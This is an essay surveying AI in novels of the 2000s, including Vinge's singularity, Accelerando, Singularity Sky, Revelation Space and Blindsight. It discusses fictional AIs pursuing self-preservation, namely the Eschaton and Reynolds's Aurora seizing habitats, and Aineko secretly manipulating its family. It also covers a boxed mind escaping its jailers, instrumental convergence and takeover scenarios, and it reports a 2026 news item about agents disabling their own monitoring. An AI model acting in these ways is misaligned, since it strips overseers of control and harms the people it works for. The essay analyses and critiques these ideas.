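# Artificial intelligence in novels of the 2000s, from Accelerando to Blindsight, Daemon and the WWW trilogy

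## The idea of the singularity and the first novels to work around it

Between 2000 and 2009 several science fiction writers, most of them British or Canadian, published novels about what an advanced artificial intelligence would be and do. Charles Stross wrote about superintelligence growing out of an economy in *Accelerando* (2005), and Peter Watts wrote about intelligence without consciousness in *Blindsight* (2006). In Daniel Suarez's *Daemon* (2006), a fairly simple program takes power, and in Robert J. Sawyer's WWW trilogy, which began in 2009, a benevolent mind emerges on the web. Alastair Reynolds and Richard Morgan wrote futures in which AI stays hidden or weak. Much of this work draws on the idea of the singularity, which the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge presented at a NASA symposium in 1993.

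### Vinge's essay and its terms

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create intelligence greater than their own, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. His singularity is the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible for humans to predict. Vinge argued that humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can test ideas in their heads instead of living or dying by them. A greater mind would be faster still, and could work on designing even better minds. Vinge credited this last idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to surpass any person in every intellectual activity could design better machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion".

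The essay names four routes to the singularity: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, computer interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvements to the brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Superintelligence means a mind far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Vinge thought most speculation about it was really about something lesser, a human-equivalent mind running very fast, which the essay calls "weak superhumanity". Even that would be hard to confine. Someone locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly would eventually come up with helpful advice that happened to open the door. "Strong superhumanity" would be a different kind of mind. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed through a thousand years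 of dog life, would arrive at any human insight.

Two more terms became standard in this literature, though neither is in Vinge's essay. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people call it slow or hard depending on its speed. An upload is a mind copied from a brain and run as software.

### Why a novelist cannot write the superintelligent character

Vinge thought science fiction writers had been the first to feel the singularity, as "an opaque wall across the future". Galactic empires had once seemed a safely distant setting for beings beyond the human. By 1993, writers who extrapolated carefully found that the future became unknowable within a few decades.

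Vinge had faced this problem himself. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) follows a chimpanzee linked to a computer, and he then tried a story about a human whose intelligence was amplified in the same way. The editor John W. Campbell rejected it, telling him "You can't write this story" and adding that nobody else could either. LessWrong's *Vinge's Law* reprints Vinge's account, along with a rule that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew from it. The rule is that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author would have to be able to think a character's thoughts to know what they would be. For example, anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play equally well by making those moves.

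Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) calls Campbell's view silly because he had published stories of space travel decades before NASA existed. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a writer in 1940 could understand how a rocket works without owning one, but could not write out a plan beyond their own understanding. The objection does work against the broader claim that a story can include nothing about such a mind. People can predict that Deep Blue will probably win without knowing where it will move. In the same way, a novelist can give a superintelligence a goal and show it succeeding, but leave out its reasoning. Speed of thought is also easier to portray than depth. Larry Niven pointed out that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, but this portrays only Vinge's weak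 superhumanity, not the strong kind.

So most writers worked around the problem. Vinge advised keeping superhumans offstage, or writing about them as children or in disguise. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* adds other methods, such as showing the change through animals or through people it bypasses. In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), characters skip over the event in suspended time and emerge on an empty Earth. *A Finite Future* (2011), an essay on his later space novels, calls the singularity "completely kooky" but says that believing in it made Vinge's fiction better, because he had to invent reasons for it not to happen so that he could keep writing about people in spaceships.

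### The Extropians list and its readers

Outside fiction, the people who took Vinge most seriously in the 1990s were the Extropians, a transhumanist movement that wanted to use technology to take people past their biological limits. It formed around the magazine *Extropy*, founded in 1988, and from 1991 its members argued about AI, uploading and space settlement on a mailing list. Yudkowsky posted there as a teenager. In a December 1996 message in a thread on "Singularity-worship", he wrote that he expected the coming "Powers" to treat humans ethically. He reasoned that the Powers would know if human lives had objective meaning, and that if human lives had no such meaning, it would not matter ethically what became of people.

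Three years later Yudkowsky (1999), in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, told a general audience that humanity's role in the cosmos "is to become or create our successors". People who expected the singularity and thought people should work to bring it about safely called themselves singularitarians. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the emphasis on safety soon grew. The anonymous C2 Wiki page *The Singularity* recommends the FAQ as a layman's introduction, but warns that Yudkowsky came to call it his greatest mistake and that anyone who thinks AIs would automatically be nice to us is deluded.

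The rationalist community formed later still, around the blog Overcoming Bias, which started in 2006, and its offshoot LessWrong, which opened in 2009. AI risk was one of its main concerns. On Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky and the economist Hanson argued at length over whether a single AI could improve itself very quickly in a hard takeoff, or "foom". The community did not exist when the first novels appeared, and any ideas that passed between the novelists and the people who later formed it went through the Extropians and the wider web in the early 2000s.

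Stross's contact with the Extropians is well documented. In *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky*, an online discussion hosted by Lebkowsky (2003), a participant said he had enjoyed the novel's parody of the Extropians. Stross replied that he was a "fellow-traveller" who had no quarrel with their goals and principles but did not accept everything they believed and found some of their proposed methods dubious. He had first met the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod through their mailing list. On 18 May 2002 the cryptographer Hal Finney told the other subscribers that a "list member" had a story up for the Hugo award. That story, "Lobsters" (2001), became the opening of *Accelerando*. It has uploaded lobsters and characters who worry that a flood of web traffic will crash their senses. In *Lobsters by Charles Stross*, Finney (2002) wrote that it read in places "like an Extropian chat room come to life".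 He was uncomfortable with a sex scene near the end and found the style a little modern, but congratulated Stross. The post shows that members of the list recognised their own talk in the story, but not which ideas Stross first met there.

Two months later the technology news site Slashdot linked to an interview with Stross. In the comments under the post, *Charles Stross Interview*, one reader suggested a page titled "The Meaning Of Life", on a site called Sysopmind, as background on the singularity. No author is named in the thread, but the page was almost certainly Yudkowsky's FAQ, since the title fits and C2 Wiki recommended the FAQ for the same purpose. Other readers linked to Vinge's essay, and one passed on a joke from the Extropians list that in the instant before the singularity, everyone should hear John Cleese announcing something completely different.

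Another commenter, Daniel, worked out a date. A human-equivalent machine could work around the clock and so replace about five technical staff at $120,000 a year each, which over two years makes it worth $1.2 million. In 2002 that sum bought 4 teraflops of computing, a twenty-fifth of the lowest estimate for a human brain. If computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months, the machine would become affordable in 7 to 22 years, with up to 7 more for programming or teaching it. Then came the takeoff. The machines would design their successors, and each doubling would take half as long as the one before:

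18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, an endless series of them fits into three years, unless some physical limit stops it first. The total came to between 10 and 32 years, which gave a date between 2012 and 2034. The last step depends on the halving, and the comment's only argument for it is that faster designers design faster. Another reader objected that AI could not yet match a lab rat.

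### Held back and hidden: Reynolds and Morgan

Vinge's essay created a problem for novelists who wanted to write about a distant future that still had people in it. Some novelists had imagined laws against thinking machines, as Frank Herbert did in *Dune*. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". A writer who kept superintelligence out of the story therefore needed a stronger obstacle than a law. Reynolds and Morgan, whom Stross counted in 2003 among the good new writers then appearing in Britain, handled this problem in quite different ways.

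Reynolds, an astrophysicist by training, used an enforcer from outside the competition. In *Revelation Space* (2000), the archaeologist Dan Sylveste studies the Amarantin, an alien species that died out some 900,000 years ago, soon after it reached space. The Inhibitors, ancient machines that wait for signs of spacefaring intelligence and then exterminate it, had killed them. In the sequel, *Redemption Ark* (2002), the Inhibitors do this because they are managing the galaxy for its collision with Andromeda, about three billion years off, and spacefaring species get in the way. Rivalry between human factions cannot undo this ban, because no faction could break it and survive.

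These books do have simulated minds, of two main kinds. An alpha-level simulation is a true upload, made from a detailed brain scan. A beta-level is a program that imitates someone from records of their behaviour, and many characters refuse to regard it as conscious, however well it talks. Sylveste consults a beta-level of his dead father Calvin and treats it with open contempt. *The Prefect* (2007) gives the central role to an alpha-level, Aurora, one of eighty volunteers whom Calvin scanned in an early experiment that went badly for nearly all of them. She survives in secret in the networks of the Glitter Band, a ring of ten thousand orbiting habitats. When she learns that a catastrophe is coming, she starts seizing the habitats to protect herself. She is faster and more widely spread than any human, but her motive is fear of death, which readers can easily understand. Reynolds can write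 her because she is, in Vinge's terms, only weakly superhuman.

Morgan's *Altered Carbon* (2002) hardly raises the question of superintelligence. Nearly everyone has a "stack" at the top of the spine that stores the mind, and the body is a replaceable "sleeve". How much people benefit depends on their wealth. The very rich keep clones and remote backups and live for centuries, while convicts sit in storage and the poor take whatever body they can get. Laurens Bancroft, one of the rich, is restored from a backup that lacks his last two days and hires the ex-soldier Takeshi Kovacs to find out who killed him. Kovacs stays at the Hendrix, a hotel run by an AI, and when gunmen come for him in the lobby, the hotel shoots them dead as soon as he has registered as a guest. Vinge had expected roughly this sort of mind in the corners of a post-human world, human-like but with a "one-sidedness, a *dedication*"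 that would look like madness in a person. He placed such minds beneath a far greater intelligence, which Morgan leaves out. Morgan also does not dwell on why minds like the Hendrix never build better ones. That is a gap by the standard of Vinge's 1993 essay, but it lets Morgan explore a possibility the essay barely discusses, that copying minds might keep the same people in charge for much longer.

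### The Eschaton's reasoning

Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003) is set after the singularity. In the late twenty-first century an AI that calls itself the Eschaton emerges from human computer networks, and nine-tenths of humanity vanish in an instant. Explorers later find them on planets scattered across thousands of light-years. Each planet has a monument on which the Eschaton denies being God and gives one order: "Thou shalt not violate causality within my historic light cone. Or else."

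The order makes sense once the physics is in view. In special relativity two events can lie so far apart that light cannot get from one to the other in time, and for such events observers in relative motion disagree about which came first. A ship that outruns light links events of this kind. Suppose it leaves Earth at twice the speed of light and arrives one year later, two light-years away. For an observer moving the same way at speed *v*, the time between departure and arrival is

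t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

For an observer moving at 0.8 of the speed of light, γ is 5/3 and t′ = 5/3 × (1 − 0.8 × 2) = −1, so the ship arrives a year before it leaves. If it flies home at twice the speed of light, as measured by this observer, it reaches Earth at the moment it set out. A faster return gets it there earlier, so faster-than-light travel lets people visit their own past.

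The Eschaton descends from humans, so its existence depends on a particular stretch of human history. Anyone who can reach that history could change it so that the Eschaton never comes into being. The Eschaton could not undo such a change, because it would no longer exist, so it has to stop the attempt beforehand. It also has a reason to keep access to the past for itself, since in the novel AI outgrew human intelligence by sending the results of computations back in time. It therefore permits faster-than-light travel and forbids only the routes that loop into the past. Paul Lucas, reviewing the book for Strange Horizons, also reads the ban as protection for the Eschaton's own time line.

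Even the scattering of humanity follows the rule. Each group of exiles went back in time one year for every light-year of distance, so a message they sent home at the speed of light could not arrive before the day they disappeared.

The Eschaton has answered violations with asteroid impacts and exploding stars, but in the main plot it relies on one hired engineer, Martin Springfield. The New Republic, a backward-looking state, sends a war fleet along a path that loops through time to surprise the Festival, a travelling civilisation of uploads that has upended one of the Republic's colonies. Springfield puts an error of 16 microseconds into the drive code. The fleet arrives slightly late, which is meant to convince its officers that the manoeuvre does not work.

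Readers learn almost nothing about what the Eschaton ultimately wants, but they can predict very well how it will respond to threats to its existence. Most goals are easier to achieve if whoever holds them continues to exist, an argument that AI safety researchers later developed as instrumental convergence. Humans in the novel can live beside a mind they do not understand because they know what threatens it and can avoid doing that. This gives them little security, because the truce depends on the Eschaton having one obvious weak point, having announced it, and wanting nothing else that humans possess. An AI that needed the same land or energy as people could reason in the same way and act much more harmfully towards them. The Eschaton's interest in human history is also not concern for human welfare. It needs the events that led to its existence, and it carried off billions of people without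 their consent. Yudkowsky's early "Powers" were supposed to be good because they were wise, whereas the Eschaton's restraint does not depend on goodness and lasts only as long as it serves the Eschaton's interests.

In Lebkowsky's discussion, Stross called the Eschaton a "tap-dance around the yawning abyss of the Vingean singularity" and a device for having fast starships without breaking causality. Asked how plausible the book was, he answered "not very", citing the faster-than-light travel and the need for a powerful force that keeps the universe fit for its characters. He thought *Accelerando*, whose chapters were then coming out in a magazine, was "a bit more rigorous" because it starts close to the present and has to go through the singularity to reach the other side.

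## Superintelligence that grows out of an economy, in Accelerando

*Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) follows one family through the singularity in nine linked stories, set roughly a decade apart and grouped into three parts, "Slow Takeoff", "Point of Inflexion" and "Singularity". Superintelligence grows out of the economy around the family as people and companies adopt whatever software gives them an edge. Nobody in the book sets out to build a superior mind, but after about half a century most of the competitors are not human.

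### From Manfred's glasses to the Vile Offspring

Manfred Macx, the hero of the early stories, gives his ideas away by patenting them and signing the patents over to a free foundation. He lives on gifts from the people he has made rich. To keep up, he absorbs more than a megabyte of text and several gigabytes of audio and video a day through glasses connected to software agents that search and filter for him. This software holds so much of his memory that when he loses the glasses, he no longer knows where he is or why he came. His daughter Amber grows up with implants, and half of her thinking runs on processors outside her skull.

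Companies change in a similar way. In "Lobsters", the fragments of a broken-up Microsoft have automated their legal work. They create subsidiaries, float them on the stock market and swap ownership so fast that a tax demand arrives after its target has ceased to exist. Manfred runs a web of firms whose officers and shareholders are other firms in the web, with regulations written in the programming language Python. A company can already own property, sign contracts and sue, so a company whose software does all of these things can operate without people. By the 2050s self-aware corporations have replaced humans as the dominant power, and a consortium of energy brokers has broken up the planet Mercury.

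The first uploads are spiny lobsters. Early in "Lobsters", Manfred gets a phone call from what seems to be a Russian AI that has learned English from *Sesame Street* and wants to defect. The callers are the lobsters, who want to get away from humans, and Manfred finds them work on an asteroid. Human uploads follow, and a copy of Amber travels to another star with dozens of companions in a ship the size of a drinks can, because sending their bodies at the same speed would take far too much energy.

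Uploads and AIs turn Mercury, Venus, Mars and the Moon into the hardware they need. This hardware is computronium, matter rearranged to do as much computing as possible, and it forms nested shells of tiny solar-powered computers around the sun. Stross calls the structure a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian dolls.

By then a system called Economics 2.0 has replaced capitalism. Crooked Timber's *Concluding Unscientific Posthuman to the Singularitarian Fragments* (2009) quotes the novel's description of it. With ordinary money, people sell what they have for a token and use the token to buy what they want, which puts one step between the two. Options add more steps because they are claims on later trades. Economics 2.0 replaces both with calculations based on what each participant desires and how they would experience the result.

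Stross leaves the details vague, but one likely effect is that a seller who can model a buyer completely can always charge the highest price that buyer will pay, so the human gains nothing from any trade. A leaflet for new arrivals on Saturn, where many refugees settle, says that nobody can really take part without "dehumanizing cognitive surgery". It lists contracts with users of Economics 2.0 among the things that are legal but stupid, alongside giving bank details to the son of the Nigerian finance minister. It also says that forming limited liability companies is banned, with a cross-reference to "singularity".

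The refugees call the minds that now run the inner solar system the Vile Offspring. The latest generation is less openly hostile to humans than earlier ones, but it wants matter, including Earth's.

The family has a robot cat, Aineko, through all of this. A review at Kara.Reviews describes it as an AI that becomes self-aware, rewrites its own program and learns that people lower their guard around something cute. Aineko is an ally at first, but by the end it turns out to have been manipulating the family all along.

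### The computing figures

Stross opens most chapters with a news bulletin that tracks the solar system's computing power. Many web copies have lost the superscripts, so that 10²⁷ appears as 1027, but the figures can be checked against each other. The planets have a combined mass of about 2×10²⁷ kg, or 2×10³⁰ grams. The novel's threshold for the singularity is one MIPS, a million instructions per second, for each gram:

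2×10³⁰ g × 1 MIPS/g = 2×10³⁰ MIPS

In the fourth story, set in the 2030s, humans supply 10²⁸ MIPS of thinking and machines supply 10³³, about 500 times the threshold. Machine capacity doubles every 20 million seconds, or seven and a half months. In the fifth story the shells around the sun reach 10⁴² MIPS, a billionfold increase. A billion is about 2³⁰, so this takes 30 doublings:

30 × 20 million seconds = 600 million seconds ≈ 19 years

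The exponents are right, because the bulletin says 10⁴² MIPS could support a billion civilisations like the one before the planets were dismantled, and 10⁴² is a billion times 10³³. The dates fit less well. The fifth story begins in the 2040s with capacity stuck at 1,000 MIPS per gram, or 2×10³³ in total, until someone dismantles the larger planets. To reach 10⁴² within about ten years, capacity would then have to double every four months. That suits a plot in which most of the new hardware arrives quickly, but the growth rate in the fourth story would not produce that increase.

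The absolute numbers are much too high. Nine billion people sharing 10²⁸ MIPS have about 10¹⁸ each, which is ten billion times the low estimate for a brain that the Slashdot reader used in 2002. In the second story, factories make 30 million chips a day with a combined power of 10²³ MIPS, or about 3×10¹⁵ each, while a good desktop chip of the 2010s managed around 10⁵. The two exaggerations nearly cancel when Stross compares people with machines, since a brain equals somewhere between several hundred and a thousand chips either way. But starting from real chips would add about 35 doublings before the threshold, or 22 years at the novel's rate.

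### Why advanced civilisations stay at home

Amber's crew finds an alien communications network around a distant brown dwarf and learns that other species have been through the same process. This raises the old question of why none of them ever reached Earth. In the novel, civilisations turn their planets into computronium and then stay close to their star, where "the bandwidth is high and latency is low". Bandwidth is how much data a link carries per second, and latency is the delay before it arrives. Sending a message to a star three light-years away and getting a reply takes six years, which is six million years of waiting for a mind running a million times faster than a human's. Anyone who left would come back to an economy that had no use for them. Competition at home eventually produces something that makes those who stayed obsolete too.

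Raemon, a moderator of LessWrong, did not believe this, and wrote in *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* (2025) that a single expansionist group would be enough to threaten all available matter. Raemon also found it unreasonable that nobody in the book sends out a self-replicating probe, since some people would surely rather rule an empty solar system than live in the slums of a crowded one.

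Another reader in the same discussion argued that even completely short-sighted traders could pay for a probe. One contract would promise ownership of a distant star when the probe arrives. A second contract, maturing slightly earlier, would promise the first, a third would promise the second, and so on back to the present. Each trader would need to look ahead only to the next sale, much as someone can buy a thirty-year bond and sell it after a week.

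The contract argument is weaker than it looks, at least inside the novel. Each contract would have to be honoured through a billion changes in the economy before the probe arrived, by that reader's own account. If a claim had a 99.9999% chance of surviving each change, its chance of surviving them all would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero. Making the contracts shorter does not help, because the number of changes stays the same. The probe argument avoids this problem because a probe that copies itself needs one launch and no later investors, and whoever sends it may not care about being paid back. Stross mentions "galaxy-sized intelligences" far away in the last chapter, so some minds in his universe evidently did spread. The bandwidth argument explains why most minds would stay at home, but it would have to hold for all of them to explain an empty sky.

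### A nice takeoff or an extinction

Raemon had brought up the novel in response to people who expect a slow AI takeoff, in which many AIs hold each other in check, defensive technology keeps pace with attacks, and something like a normal economy continues. Raemon thought they were picturing only the first few years, and that *Accelerando* was a rare attempt to follow their assumptions for decades. In the book, a planetary immune system that grew out of the World Health Organization contains a million outbreaks of runaway nanomachines, and the posthumans leave Earth alone for a long time. Raemon called this about as optimistic as such a world could coherently be, but still doubted that humans would survive as well as they seem to in the last chapter.

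In the follow-up, *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025), Raemon guesses that most biological humans would die or die out 10 to 80 years after such a takeoff, and that 80 is unrealistically long. Drawing on Robin Hanson, Raemon argues that digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and that those that grab more resources leave more copies. Generous minds can spare Earth while there is unused matter elsewhere in the solar system, but once that matter runs out, natural selection favours minds that do not. This would happen even if the first generations of AI were all kind, unless they agreed early on to prevent it.

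Stross replied that his novel was "a lot less optimistic" than Raemon thought. Its narrator, Aineko, is a superintelligence that is not benevolent. By the eighth chapter most of humanity is dead, and the survivors in the ninth are simulations that Aineko runs for its own reasons. Stross repeated the point in May 2026, posting as cstross in a Hacker News discussion titled *Accelerando (2005)* (eamag, 2026). He told readers never to believe anyone who called the book pro-AI, because "by the end of the book our entire species is extinct" except as simulations or memories.

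Parts of the text fit this reading well. The bulletin in the last chapter describes human settlement as an "infestation" and a person as an "unoptimized instance" that lasts two to three billion seconds, or about 63 to 95 years. No human would write like that, but an AI narrator might. The leaflet on Saturn has already told some new arrivals that their memories are fabrications and that they have never been alive before, so a simulated person in this world could easily not know they were simulated. But the same chapter also describes people building colonies and trading through wormholes, and says their grandparents would mostly recognise them. The bulletin doesn't rule out taking the survivors literally, as Raemon did. Stross's comments are good evidence of what he meant, but a reader with only the book could reasonably finish it unsure.

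The eighth chapter puts the population at either six billion or sixty billion, depending on whether simulated people count as people. Aineko is frightening because, however good the simulations are, the people in them exist only as long as they are useful to it, and it has been manipulating their family from the start. One Hacker News reader overlooked this when he or she told Stross that the book was optimistic. The reader argued that simulating humans solves whole classes of their problems, and that Stross had given no sign that the simulations were imperfect.

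Stross and Raemon are close on the main point. Both think unmodified humans lose in this kind of economy, even without a malicious AI or a sudden hard takeoff.

### Stross's arguments against the singularity

In *Three arguments against the singularity* (2011), Stross complained of emails from readers who took him for a "fire-breathing extropian zealot". His short answer was that Santa Claus does not exist. His longer answer argued against AI, uploading and the idea that we live in a simulation, though he added that he could not prove any of them impossible.

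Stross argued that superintelligence would have to come by way of human-equivalent AI, which nobody has much reason to build. Human intelligence evolved to help primates survive. Customers want machines that understand hints, but not machines that get bored, sleep a third of the time or have plans of their own. A conscious program would also raise the question of whether switching it off is murder, so governments might restrict such research. Stross liked the novelist Karl Schroeder's idea that designers could build an AI whose sense of self is centred on its owner. It would have no more reason to turn on that person than people have to shoot themselves. He expected machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain", and no takeoff, hard or slow.

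He thought uploading might be possible, but expected it to cause a worse religious conflict than the one over abortion, because a copied mind would challenge belief in an immortal soul. He also noted that human minds evolved to live in bodies, and quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared an uploaded human among native AIs to a deep-sea diver plodding among dolphins.

In his simulation argument, the philosopher Nick Bostrom reasons that if advanced civilisations run many simulations of their ancestors, most minds like ours are probably simulated. Stross replied that nobody inside a simulation could test this, and that beings able to run one would be unlikely to simulate ancestors as primitive as us.

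In *Stross on Singularity* (2011), Hanson replied that he enjoyed the novels but found the essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". He wrote that most thoughtful believers in the singularity already agree that designers would leave out human failings and that unmodified uploads would eventually lose out. They disagree about when AI will arrive, how fast it will improve and whether the growth will be concentrated in one place, and Stross had not addressed any of this. On simulations, Hanson pointed out that a tiny fraction of an enormous number can still be large. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. If there are one day 10²⁰ descendants and one in a million of them simulates a single ancestor, there will be 10¹⁴ simulated people, a thousand for every real one. Still, Stross had ended his essay with a link to a post in which Hanson gave his own reasons for doubting that a self-improving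 AI would take off.

Other rationalist readers attacked the AI argument more directly. They argued that rules against dangerous research do not stop everyone, and that a machine can have a reason to become smarter whatever its goal is, even without human boredom or ambition, since intelligence helps with most goals. The essay also does not argue against Stross's best-known route to superintelligence. It deals with AI modelled on people, but the superintelligence in *Accelerando* comes largely from companies, which people build to pursue their own gains.

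As of late 2026, the essay is right that AI companies would not copy human laziness or the need for sleep, and that they would sell their models mostly as assistants. Its forecast of no exponential growth has failed. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, reported that the length of task AI can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. That is faster than the doubling of computing power in *Accelerando*, though the two measure different things. These assistants are also less obedient than Stross expected. ABC News (October 2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, described agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety checks. Nobody had asked for or wanted this, and it did not require a humanlike personality.

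### The Torment Nexus and the bubble

In November 2023 Stross gave a talk in Stuttgart that he published on his blog as *We're Sorry We Created the Torment Nexus*. The title comes from a joke by the writer Alex Blechman, in which a technology company proudly announces that it has built the horror that a novel warned against building. Stross complained that technology billionaires had grown up on science fiction and were now using it as a plan. He said that science fiction writers had mostly been trying to entertain people and pay their bills, and had inherited many of their assumptions from earlier editors and writers without examining them.

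He also took up the term TESCREAL, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined to criticise a group of movements that includes transhumanism, singularitarianism, rationalism and longtermism. In the 2025 exchange with Raemon, Stross called the whole group "a re-implementation of Christianity" by people who had dropped God but kept the pattern they were raised with. He also described it as a religion to the news agency AFP that year. An upload that outlives the body does resemble a soul, and the singularity resembles the end of days. But Stross's comparison is about why people find the ideas attractive, and it cannot settle whether they are true. Raemon asked what a sensible attempt to predict and prepare for the future would look like if it avoided the resemblance. Stross answered that he was a sceptic, and described a novel he was writing in which TESCREAL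 beliefs spread between civilisations and cause holy wars.

In the same reply, written no later than early October 2025, he said that current AI was "definitely not actual intelligence-in-a-box" but a hype bubble, and that he was "pretty certain" it would burst within the next few months. One reader asked for a testable forecast, such as the probability that the chipmaker Nvidia would lose a fifth of its value in six months. Raemon agreed that there was a bubble, but pointed out that the internet had gone on to dominate the market after the dotcom crash.

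The forecast was wrong on timing, because the Nasdaq set a record a year later, in October 2026. A serious fall followed. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that the index dropped 5.5% on 5 November, which left it about 12% below the record. The fall gives some support to the view that AI shares were overpriced, but little to Stross's other claim, that there was nothing behind the hype but gullible investors. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue from customers at $100 billion by July 2026.

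### OpenClaw and the lobsters

In early 2026, a lobster became a mascot for real software agents. OpenClaw, by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, is an open-source program that lets a language model act on its user's behalf. It can read email, run commands and use websites, and it takes instructions through messaging apps. In late January, Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a forum where such agents post and reply to each other while people watch.

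Many readers thought of *Accelerando* at once. In the Hacker News discussion, one wrote that Manfred basically has a future version of OpenClaw in his glasses. That part of the comparison is fair, since Manfred sends agents off to do research and report back, which is what people use OpenClaw for. The lobsters are a poorer match, because they are copied animal brains that want their freedom, while OpenClaw's lobster is a mascot and the model behind the program learned from human writing. Another reader wrote that the lobsters were an AI that used a language model to communicate, whereas "All we have is the LLM".

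Several people in the discussion suspected that the name was a tribute to Stross, but none of them offered a statement from Steinberger or any other evidence. A simpler explanation is that it grew out of a pun on Claude, Anthropic's model. The program was first called Clawdbot, then Moltbot after Anthropic objected, and then OpenClaw. The claw in the pun could have suggested a lobster even to someone who hadn't read the story.

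## Intelligence without consciousness, in Blindsight

Stross fills *Accelerando* with self-aware companies and posthuman minds but says little about whether any of them feel anything. Peter Watts, a Canadian novelist with a doctorate in marine biology, made that question the subject of *Blindsight* (2006). In the interview *Peter Watts*, he told John Knych that the idea came from an afterword by the biologist Richard Dawkins, which he had read about fifteen years before writing the book. As Watts remembers it, Dawkins listed consciousness as one of biology's great unsolved mysteries, because one can easily imagine a "meat robot" that does everything people do without being aware of any of it.

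The title refers to a real condition in which people have working eyes but damage to the visual parts of the brain. They report that they cannot see, yet they may still catch an object thrown to them, as *'Blindsight' by Peter Watts* (2024), a review of the novel, explains.

### What "consciousness" can mean

Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* defines intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals by flexible means". This definition covers what a system can do, whether or not it is aware of doing it. Self-awareness is knowledge of oneself, such as knowing that one exists and being able to think about one's own thoughts. Felt experience is harder to define, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) explains it through examples in *AI and Consciousness*. The sting of a pinched hand is an experience, as is a tune hummed silently, but the early visual processing by which the brain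 works out an object's shape from the light reaching the eye is not one.

*Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that someone who asks whether a dog is conscious may want to know if it really understands things, if it knows that it exists, or if it has feelings. People often mix up these questions, but the answers can differ. A chess program plays brilliantly and probably feels nothing, and a newborn baby probably feels pain without being able to think about itself.

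### Rorschach and the Chinese room

The main story of Watts's *Blindsight* begins in the 2080s, after thousands of alien probes have burned up over Earth. The ship *Theseus* goes to find out who sent them. Half a light year from home, the crew reach Rorschach, a city-sized vessel orbiting a failed star. It speaks English and answers every question, but tells them very little.

The linguist Susan James shares her brain with three other personalities, and between them they talk to Rorschach for hours. They grow suspicious and start testing it with ambiguous sentences. One says that "our cousins lie about the family tree" and that "we do not like annoying cousins". The cousins could be telling lies or lying around, and either they are annoying or the speaker dislikes annoying them. Rorschach just asks to hear more about the tree, whereas someone who understood would ask which meaning she intended.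 It also ignores an invented word, "Hobblinites", and takes no offence at an obscene insult. James concludes that it has learned the rules of human conversation without knowing what any of it means, and the ship's biologist says they are talking to a Chinese room.

The philosopher John Searle proposed this thought experiment in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room with a huge rulebook. People outside pass in slips of paper written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes the rules prescribe and passes the result back. If the rules are good enough, the people outside believe they are talking to a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that the man does exactly what a computer does when it runs a program, yet understands no Chinese, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

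The usual reply is that the man is only one part, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system but still would not know what the shapes meant. Defenders of the reply say that the memorised rules would amount to a second mind, which the man could not consult. Siri Keeton, the narrator of *Blindsight*, sides with them. He calls Searle's argument a fallacy and points out that nobody expects a single neuron to understand English.

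The plot partly supports Siri. When the crew send a probe closer, Rorschach guesses that a consultant has told them nobody is there. It accuses them of thinking that it is "nothing but a Chinese Room" and threatens to take Susan first. Inferring what others believe from their behavior is a large part of what most people mean by understanding. Whether Rorschach has experiences is a separate question, and James's traps could not test for that, since a conscious person with poor English might also have fallen into them.

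### The scramblers, Siri and the Captain

Rorschach contains creatures the crew call scramblers. They have many arms, look a little like brittle stars and have no genes. Human eyes jump several times a second, and the brain ignores what comes in during each jump, so one scrambler stays unnoticed in full view by moving only during the jumps. The crew capture two others and lock them in separate cells. The two signal to each other by tapping, and James uses this to communicate with them and set them problems. They solve the problems very well, but the crew find no sign that either has a self.

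This is how the novel explains the conflict. Human broadcasts are full of talk about selves and feelings, and an unconscious mind that tries to decode them spends effort without learning anything useful. A signal that wastes the receiver's resources works like a virus, so the receiver infers that the sender is hostile. The critic John Clute put the scramblers' message to humanity as "Shut up", in a review that Watts quoted on his blog, *No Moods, Ads, or Cutesy Fucking Icons* (2006). The inference from useless to hostile is weak, because a mind that can guess what the crew believe should also be able to notice that humans waste each other's time in the same way.

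Siri raises the same problem in a human. When he was a child, surgeons removed half of his brain to stop his epilepsy, and his best friend decided that the real Siri had died. He learned to get along by recording and copying how people behaved. As an adult he works as a "synthesist", explaining the work of specialists to people at home without understanding it himself. He reads people in the same way, from their pauses and twitches, and he tells his girlfriend that he is a Chinese room. But he remembers her with pain and spends the book trying to recover what he lost. His case shows that someone can get by socially on learned rules, though such a person may still have feelings.

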